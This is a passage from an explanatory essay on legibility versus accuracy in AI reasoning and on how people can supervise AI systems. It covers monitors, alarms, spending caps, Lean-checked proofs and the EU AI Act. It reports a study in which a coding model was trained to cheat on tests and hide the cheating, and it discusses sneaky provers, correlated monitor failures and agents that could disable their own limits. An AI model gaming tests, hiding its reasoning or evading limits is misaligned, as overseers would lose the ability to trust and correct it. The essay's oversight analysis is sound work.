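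By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions just as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 percent and the correctness-only model's at 80 percent, a tax of 20 percentage points.

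That figure depends on how the researchers ran the training. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation made training unstable and led to gibberish, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Stopping the correctness training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, would have made the tax look smaller. The researchers also used only one set of fairly easy problems.

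### Separating the working from the explanation

In this experiment, the model's working also had to serve as its explanation to the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this limited the model's accuracy, and suggested having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. They also trained a sneaky translator, which had access to the right answer, to write arguments for a wrong one.

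| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. The last row shows Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, which they acknowledge may have done badly partly because the model couldn't reason before writing its solution. They also used a small model from 2023, so the 35-point gap is a poor guide to how much accuracy the older method would lose today.

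Nobody has tested whether people can judge the translations. They generally became shorter and better structured, but this doesn't show that readers can spot the mistakes in them. The gap matters because the solver is wrong 43 percent of the time, and the translator then has to write up a wrong answer. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator's objective is to make even those write-ups convincing. In practice, Kim and Lee deducted points when the write-up of a wrong answer was more convincing than average, but deducted even more when it was less convincing.

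A translation is also a separate justification for the solver's answer, not a record of how the solver reached it. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the solver's reasoning. A reviewer can use a good translation to check the answer, but if they trace back through it to find where they disagree, they may dispute a step the solver never took.

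The translator also adds computation and delay, because a second model has to run before anybody can read the result. Commercial products already do something similar. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning, and that several Anthropic models leave the reasoning out by default. Unlike Kim and Lee's translations, an ordinary summary doesn't have to contain enough detail for a verifier to check the answer.

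### How many errors reviewers must catch

Whether a legibility tax is worthwhile depends on how many more errors reviewers catch in the readable version. Out of 1,000 problems, a system with 80 percent accuracy gets 200 wrong, and a more readable one with 60 percent accuracy gets 400 wrong. If reviewers catch none of the first system's errors, they must catch more than half of the readable system's errors for fewer to go unnoticed.

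Reviewers usually catch some errors in both. Let *c* be the share they catch in the more accurate system and *d* the share they catch in the readable one. The readable system lets fewer errors through if

*400 × (1 − d) < 200 × (1 − c)*

which simplifies to

*d > (1 + c) ÷ 2*

| Errors caught in the accurate system | Errors reviewers must catch in the readable one |
|---|---|
| None | More than 50% |
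| 20% | More than 60% |
| 50% | More than 75% |
| 80% | More than 90% |

This standard is hard to meet. The graph display tested by Zhou and colleagues raised the share of faulty steps that students found from 66 to 85 percent. If the display had also doubled the number of errors, even that improvement would only just have been worthwhile, because reviewers would have needed to catch more than 83 percent of the errors to miss fewer than before.

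If reviewers only have time to read a random 8 percent of the answers, they will catch at most about 8 percent of the errors. The readable system then lets through at least 368 errors per 1,000 problems, while the accurate one lets through at most 200. A company that can't afford the reviewers would do better to buy the accurate system.

The halves in the formula come from the fact that the readable system makes twice as many errors. For other systems, let *a* be the accurate system's error rate and *r* the readable system's. The condition becomes

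*d > 1 − (a ÷ r) × (1 − c)*

The ratio of the error rates matters here, not the difference between them. Suppose that reviewers catch none of the accurate system's errors and that the readable system is four percentage points less accurate. If accuracy falls from 80 to 76 percent, reviewers need to catch more than about 17 percent of the readable system's errors to make up for the loss. If it falls from 99 to 95 percent, there are five times as many errors, and reviewers need to catch more than 80 percent of them. The same loss of accuracy therefore becomes harder to justify as systems improve. Kim and Lee's translator avoids this problem because it adds almost no errors, so nearly any improvement in reviewing would justify it, leaving aside the extra computing and delay.

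The calculation counts only the errors that get through. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the readable system's errors, 160 get through instead of 200, but somebody has to redo the other 240 problems. Reviewers also reject some correct answers, which adds work. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, so it would be misleading if reviewers mostly caught the trivial ones.

### What written reasoning costs in computing and time

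A language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer reasoning takes more computing and keeps the user waiting longer. Developers can train a model to write less, or let it do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

Internal reasoning can use fewer tokens and be more accurate. In *LaTER* (2026), a model explores a problem internally, then writes out reasoning to check its ideas and answer. It scored 80 percent on AIME 2025, an American maths competition, compared with 70 percent for ordinary written reasoning, and used 33 percent fewer tokens. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is three problems. The method keeps a written stage because purely internal reasoning can do worse on tasks that need exact checking.

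A model's internal reasoning may be recoverable afterwards. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple mathematical conversion turned the internal steps of one type of model back into text with high fidelity. If this also works on the largest models, readers could get an account drawn from the process itself, which Kim and Lee's translator doesn't guarantee.

Written reasoning can become shorter without becoming less informative. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models to write less and scored how much the reasoning helped other models predict the trained models' answers to similar questions. The score fell in 11 of 15 settings. In one of the worst, the reasoning became about 70 percent shorter and the score dropped from 38 to about 21. But a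 different model's reasoning became 65 percent shorter and its score rose from 30 to 33.

Most of the losses occurred because the models had begun to give different answers to the same question, which a longer explanation couldn't have fixed. The models mentioned being influenced by a user's opinion or a misleading hint about as often as before, except in some cases where their reasoning had become extremely short.

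Developers may also be able to restore some of the reasoning a model has stopped writing out. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a large open model to shorten its reasoning, and its score for readability and completeness on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its output easier to predict. This recovered 56 percent of the loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24 percent of the loss and kept 73 percent of the reduction.

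Language models did the reading in both studies, so neither shows what a person would have noticed. People may benefit more than models do from shorter text, because they read more slowly. If a developer can halve the reasoning without dropping a step the reviewer needs, the system uses less computing and responds sooner, and the reviewer has less to read.

### Readable reasoning and accuracy

Some models mix languages when they reason, which makes their reasoning hard to follow for anyone who reads only one of the languages. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave a model 500 maths problems in Chinese, and it mixed some English into its reasoning on 77 percent of them. When they forced it to use only Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But on questions like those in China's college entrance exam, it did better in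 Chinese alone.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a gentler method, which rewards a model during training for keeping to one language. In a test on a small model, this left its maths results about the same and made its coding slightly worse. These losses are much smaller than Kirchner's 20 points, but keeping to one language is also a much weaker requirement than reasoning so that a reader can spot every mistake.

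There is also some evidence that people find it hard to read the kind of reasoning that models learn most from. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning. Three of them learned most from the model DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning. But when 100 people each rated one kind, they rated R1's reasoning the hardest to follow and about twice as mentally demanding as short, correct derivations generated by a program. The study asked people how well they had understood the reasoning but didn't test whether they could find errors in it.

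Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 12 open models' reasoning to weaker models and checked whether the weaker models could then reach the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th for helpfulness, while the third most accurate ranked first. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also finds only a weak and inconsistent relationship between how capable a model is and how informative its reasoning is. A capable model can therefore have informative reasoning, though neither result shows that making a given model more readable would have no drawbacks.

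Sometimes readability and performance improve together. Anwar and colleagues trained a coding model to cheat on tests and hide it. After they then trained it to write more informative reasoning, the share of its programs that really worked rose from 11 to 49 percent, largely because it cheated less. A model that hadn't learned to cheat would have less to gain.

### Whether simple models lose anything

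The idea of a legibility tax depends on the assumption that more accurate systems are harder to follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed that assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), arguing that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, income and debts, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. One example is a model that uses three short rules about age, sex and past offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret.

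Rudin also gave a general reason to expect this. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Finding it can still take a lot of skilled work. The argument is strongest for predictions from tables of facts, such as loan decisions, and much weaker for jobs like writing software, where nobody has found a short set of rules that could replace a language model.

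In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that proven accuracy can matter more to patients than an explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. His argument is persuasive when good trials exist, but a bank or hospital that hasn't tested its program properly can't appeal to its accuracy.

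Even if a simple model is no less accurate than a complex one, its users may not benefit from being able to follow it. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a simple pricing formula corrected its worst mistake less than people who couldn't.

The bank can measure the trade-off for its own loans by running a simple program and a complicated one on old applications. It knows which borrowers repaid, so it can count how many of them each program would have refused. It can't count the mistakes among people it turned down, because it never found out whether they would have repaid.

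## Supervising without following each step

The bank could avoid most of these drawbacks by using the most accurate program it can find and no longer asking its officers to follow the program's steps. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, which applies only if somebody must monitor the details. The officers would then rely on acceptability checks, judging a decision or its result without following how the program reached it.

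Bainbridge doubted that supervisors could do this by judgement alone. But the bank can also write a standard for acceptable decisions in advance and compare the program's decisions with it. The hardest part is writing the standard, because the check will miss whatever the standard leaves out.

### Testing the result

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, the computer scientist Jérémie Lumbroso describes having AI agents build a whole mobile app in a programming language he never needed to read. He knew what people needed to do with the app, so he could check it by trying each task in his specification and looking at screenshots the agents sent him. When he found the text on one screen too small, he told the agents that people had to take in that screen within a second, which gave them a principle for later choices. Lumbroso offers this as an illustration. He had no comparison, and a skilled person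 might have got a good app from the agents another way.

A tester needs a list of tasks and the right outcome for each before starting. An app could pass every test on the list and still store passwords where anyone can read them. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the silent defects were still there after a check had passed.

Tests can also be wrong. An agent that writes both a program and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both. A developer can check the tests by putting a known mistake into the program and seeing whether any fail. Lumbroso also wants agents to list in every report what they did not verify. This gives the reviewer somewhere to start, though the agent can get the list wrong too.

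### Auditing many decisions at once

Some faults show only across many decisions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw defendants' risk scores and could decide how to use them. Among defendants with the same score, the judges' choices varied with the defendant's race. Judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many sentences together. The fault lay with the judges, who could depart from the program's advice, so an audit should cover supervisors' decisions as well as the program's.

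Suppose the bank's program approves 60 percent of applicants in one group and 54 percent in another, with *n* applicants in each. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it, is

*√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.46) ÷ n)*

With 100 applicants in each group, this comes to 7 percentage points, so a 6-point gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 it comes to 2.2 points, and luck is no longer a good explanation. The gap might still exist because the second group has lower incomes. The auditor has to decide which groups to compare and which differences would justify a gap. It is better to do this before seeing the results, because anyone who compares enough groups will find a gap somewhere.

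An audit also comes too late for the applicants it covers. The program refused 460 of the 1,000 applicants in the second group. At the first group's rate it would have refused 400, but the audit can't show which applicants make up the extra 60. A second analyst can check the first one's calculation, but both will get a wrong result if the bank's records are wrong.

### Alarms on alarms

An automated monitor can watch each decision as it happens. Bainbridge thought operators needed such help whenever they had to notice a rare event quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". Somebody has to decide beforehand what sets off the alarm and how sensitive it is. If it is too sensitive, the operator faces many flashing red lights, which Bainbridge expected to confuse people more than help them. The operator gets no warning if the alarm isn't sensitive enough or if a failure looks like normal running.

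A second monitor helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, the software missed about 11 percent of the dangerous commands. If a second monitor also missed 11 percent and its misses were independent of the first one's, the two together would miss about 1.2 percent. If both missed the same commands, they would still miss 11 percent. Two copies of the same language model are probably closer to the second case.

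Bainbridge mentions a practical way to make a check independent. Engineers had suggested wiring the instruments for the most important readings directly to the control panel and using computer displays only for numerical detail, so that the operator could still see the main readings if the computer failed. Bainbridge calls this suggestion ironic but sensible.

Companies can also have agents supervise other agents, with a person at the top. Lumbroso warns that an agent working for approval learns what its supervisor accepts, which isn't quite what the task requires. With several layers, each one works towards its own estimate of what the layer above will accept, and the errors add up unnoticed. More layers can therefore make the person at the top less well informed. That person can at least test the chain by introducing a known fault at the bottom and checking whether the alarm reaches them.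 The test takes a few minutes and doesn't require them to stay alert for months waiting for a real fault.

### Limits that stop the machine

A fixed limit doesn't require anyone to make a judgment while the machine is running. The designer chooses in advance a quantity to measure, a permitted range and a safe state for the machine to enter when the quantity leaves that range. A company might cap an agent's spending at $1,000 a day and suspend the agent when it reaches the cap.

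The range is hard to set when the right value keeps changing, as it does in Bainbridge's batch processes. The safe state can also be hard to find. If the company suspends an agent halfway through moving a customer database, it may end up with two incomplete copies.

A limit also doesn't catch harm within the permitted range, so the agent could waste $999 every day. Because automatic control can mask a fault, Bainbridge also wanted the system to monitor the process for unusual movements. On the Boeing 747 that lost an engine, an alarm tied to the size of the autopilot's corrections could have warned the crew while the plane was still holding its course.

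Someone has to trigger the shutdown now and then to make sure it works. The machine should also be unable to change or disable the shutdown, since a spending cap doesn't limit an agent that can edit the file containing the cap.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest test of supervising without following each step, because mathematicians can state exactly what they want and a correct proof is conclusive. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems, and mathematicians had to decide how to accept results they hadn't followed.

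One of these results takes only a few minutes to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a rule stretches space around each point. If it isn't zero at a point, the rule is reversible near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole rule is reversible, so two different inputs can never give the same output. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out an example, found with the AI model Fable, that turns *x*, *y* and *z* into three new numbers:

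- *u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)*
- *v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)*
- *w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false. Anyone who can handle fractions can check these outputs. For the second input, *xy* is −3/2 and 1 + *xy* is −1/2, so *u* is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4. The check is the same whether the model found the formulas by insight or by luck.

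The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow obeying them could reach unlimited speed in a finite time, and in September OpenAI proved that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need about 940 eight-hour days to read them all.

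Nobody has to read them, because the model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can repeat the check, so mathematicians don't have to take OpenAI's word for the result.

### What the computer doesn't check

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to make sure that the statement is the one they care about. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any of them settles it. OpenAI proved the two in which the flow breaks down, and its proof applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. A reader who knew only that "the equations blow up" might wrongly assume that the flow breaks down without an outside force, and the formal check can't correct that misunderstanding.

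The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2008, implies that a quantum computer can't be exponentially faster than an ordinary one at answering questions about random data. In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the four final theorems passed checks in two independent versions of Lean. The company says in its notes that a person must confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture as Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published it. One of the theorems also relies on a result by other researchers that nobody had translated into Lean.

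Matching the statement is far less work than following the proof, but it takes someone who knows the subject, because a wrong definition can look reasonable to anyone else. Here, experts also read the proof, including four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August. Aaronson considers the proof correct but doesn't fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

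Supervisors can't always read what they need to check. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 and published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how mathematicians can trust a checker when they can't read what it checked. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written the kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version. This answers Bainbridge's worry about who watches the alarm well. The checker is also much simpler than the AI model and works very differently, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

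### What understanding adds to a correct proof

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, evidently think someone should understand a proof even if a computer can settle whether it is correct. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for the 2027 conference writes that AI has made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. Every submission must now include a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but an author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

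The committee wants the video because a conference is also a place to meet and learn, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their papers, or say what should come next, are of little use to the audience. The video isn't used to check proofs, since the paper must contain every proof and the video may not correct one. The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, so it also limited each author to five. It describes all these rules as experiments. The video may be a weak test, since an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody in the recording asks questions.

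Tao describes other benefits of understanding in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, all of which are lost when a proof goes straight from the question to the answer. He says people who work out a proof by hand become better mathematicians, notice new research directions and leave a record of what didn't work.

The Jacobian example illustrates the difference. Tao writes that the formulas look like a "massive miracle" on their own. The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which vanish, although a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Someone has since explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote the explanation so that less of it looks like luck. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions when he did so in July. The three inputs provide no information about that case, but a mathematician who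 knows why the example works may be better able to judge whether a similar one could exist there.

Sometimes people only need to know that a result is correct. David Turturean, who built the system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, called the proof a negative result that lets researchers stop pursuing one approach. They can stop without understanding the proof. Understanding matters more when someone has to build on a result or adapt it to a new problem.

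### Decisions without a theorem

Few decisions outside mathematics have a standard this exact. Even in science, the obvious test can favour the wrong answer. Patel points out in *Terence Tao* that Copernicus's model, with the planets in circular orbits around the sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which put the earth at the centre. A supervisor who judged the theories by how well they predicted the planets' positions would have rejected the better one. Astronomers eventually chose well, but Patel doubts that anyone could write down the judgement they used.

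The bank has a similar problem. It can't state "this loan is good" as a theorem. It sees repayments only years later, and only from applicants it approved. People also disagree about how much risk the bank should take.

Some parts of the decision have exact standards. The bank could have a computer prove that its program never approves anyone under 18, or that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. A software company could prove that an agent's sandbox stops it from writing outside one folder. These proofs cover every possible case, including those nobody thought to test. But a program could satisfy both of the bank's conditions by refusing everyone, so the bank would still need audits of the results and people who can deal with unusual applicants.

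### What the AI Act requires of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include programs that assess whether people are creditworthy. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

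None of these provisions requires the system to decide by methods a person can follow. A loan officer can interpret a score of 30 without knowing how the program calculated it, provided the officer knows that about 30 in 100 borrowers with that score fail to repay. The article is therefore compatible with acceptability checks. It gives the officer the power to override the program, but the officer still needs a way to tell when to use that power.

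Overseers must also be able to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. Awareness alone may not change much, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect in the vigilance experiments.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. The amending text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows the European Commission to limit Article 14 and related duties for some products if other EU law already protects people at least as well.

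### What the person affected can demand

The person a decision affects has different rights, which already apply in the EU. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the firm had reached its assessment. In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 on what the firm had to explain. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case.

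Listing every step of an automated decision is not enough to explain it. *Why Algorithmic Transparency Matters* (2025) quotes the judgment, which rejects both a complex formula and "the detailed description of all the steps in automated decision-making" because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The firm must instead describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. The word "actually" rules out a plausible justification that played no part in the decision. *Why Algorithmic Transparency Matters* concludes that nobody should deploy a system they can't explain. The Court's own summary is narrower, since it sets out what people are entitled to know and doesn't ban any kind of program.

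The Court also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The bank that refused a loan because the applicant had $200 a month left over and needed $300 could write that it would have approved the loan if their debt payments had been $100 a month lower. The applicant would then know what had to change, but not that the bank had counted a car loan they had already paid off. If the bank adds that it counted $500 a month in debt payments, the applicant can spot the mistake immediately, while the loan officer, who knows the bank's rules much better, would have had to look up whether the car loan was paid off.

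*Cybernetic and Epistemic* similarly proposes that every important choice an AI agent makes should come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that an outsider can test. The bank's statement meets this standard. An auditor can test it without following any of the program's steps, by lowering the debt payments by $100 and running the program again. If the program still refuses the loan, the explanation was false.

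Supervisors and the people affected therefore need different things. A supervisor may have only seconds for each of many decisions, so an alarm or an audit can be more useful than an explanation. An applicant is concerned with a single decision and gains nothing from learning that the program is right 95 percent of the time. A full list of steps may be useless to the applicant but help an investigator find the faulty one. The Court allows for this difference in its treatment of trade secrets. A firm that wants to withhold something as a secret must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see.

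### Green's objection

Requiring a human overseer may do harm if the overseer can't do the job. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. Green read the evidence as suggesting that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a faulty program because an official is there to correct it, and the agency and the program's supplier can avoid responsibility when the official fails.

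Bainbridge wrote that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. This gives organisations a reason to keep a person in place whether or not that person can do anything useful. The permission-prompt study suggests that such a person might provide little protection.

Before the agency adopts a program, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Johann Laux starts from similar evidence in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) but puts more emphasis on repairing oversight. Laux argues that institutions should expect overseers to be fallible and build in checks on them, as democracies do with people in power.

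In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso sees nothing wrong with a one-word approval if the reasons are on record and the person has read them. He thinks oversight fails when someone approves a decision whose grounds nobody could retrieve. Requiring a record would make empty approvals easier to expose, but it wouldn't give officials the time or skill to use the record.

Overseers can also be useful without being good at catching errors. An official who misses nearly every mistake in a pile of 2,000 refusals can still help the applicant who turns up with proof that the car loan is paid off. Without the official, that applicant would have nobody to show it to. This is a good reason to keep someone with the power to reverse decisions, but it doesn't justify adopting a program that would be unacceptable without them. Green's objection is strongest where an agency relies on the overseer to make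 a bad program safe. Before buying the program, the agency could test whether that works by giving its officials old cases with known errors, and it could publish how many they catch.
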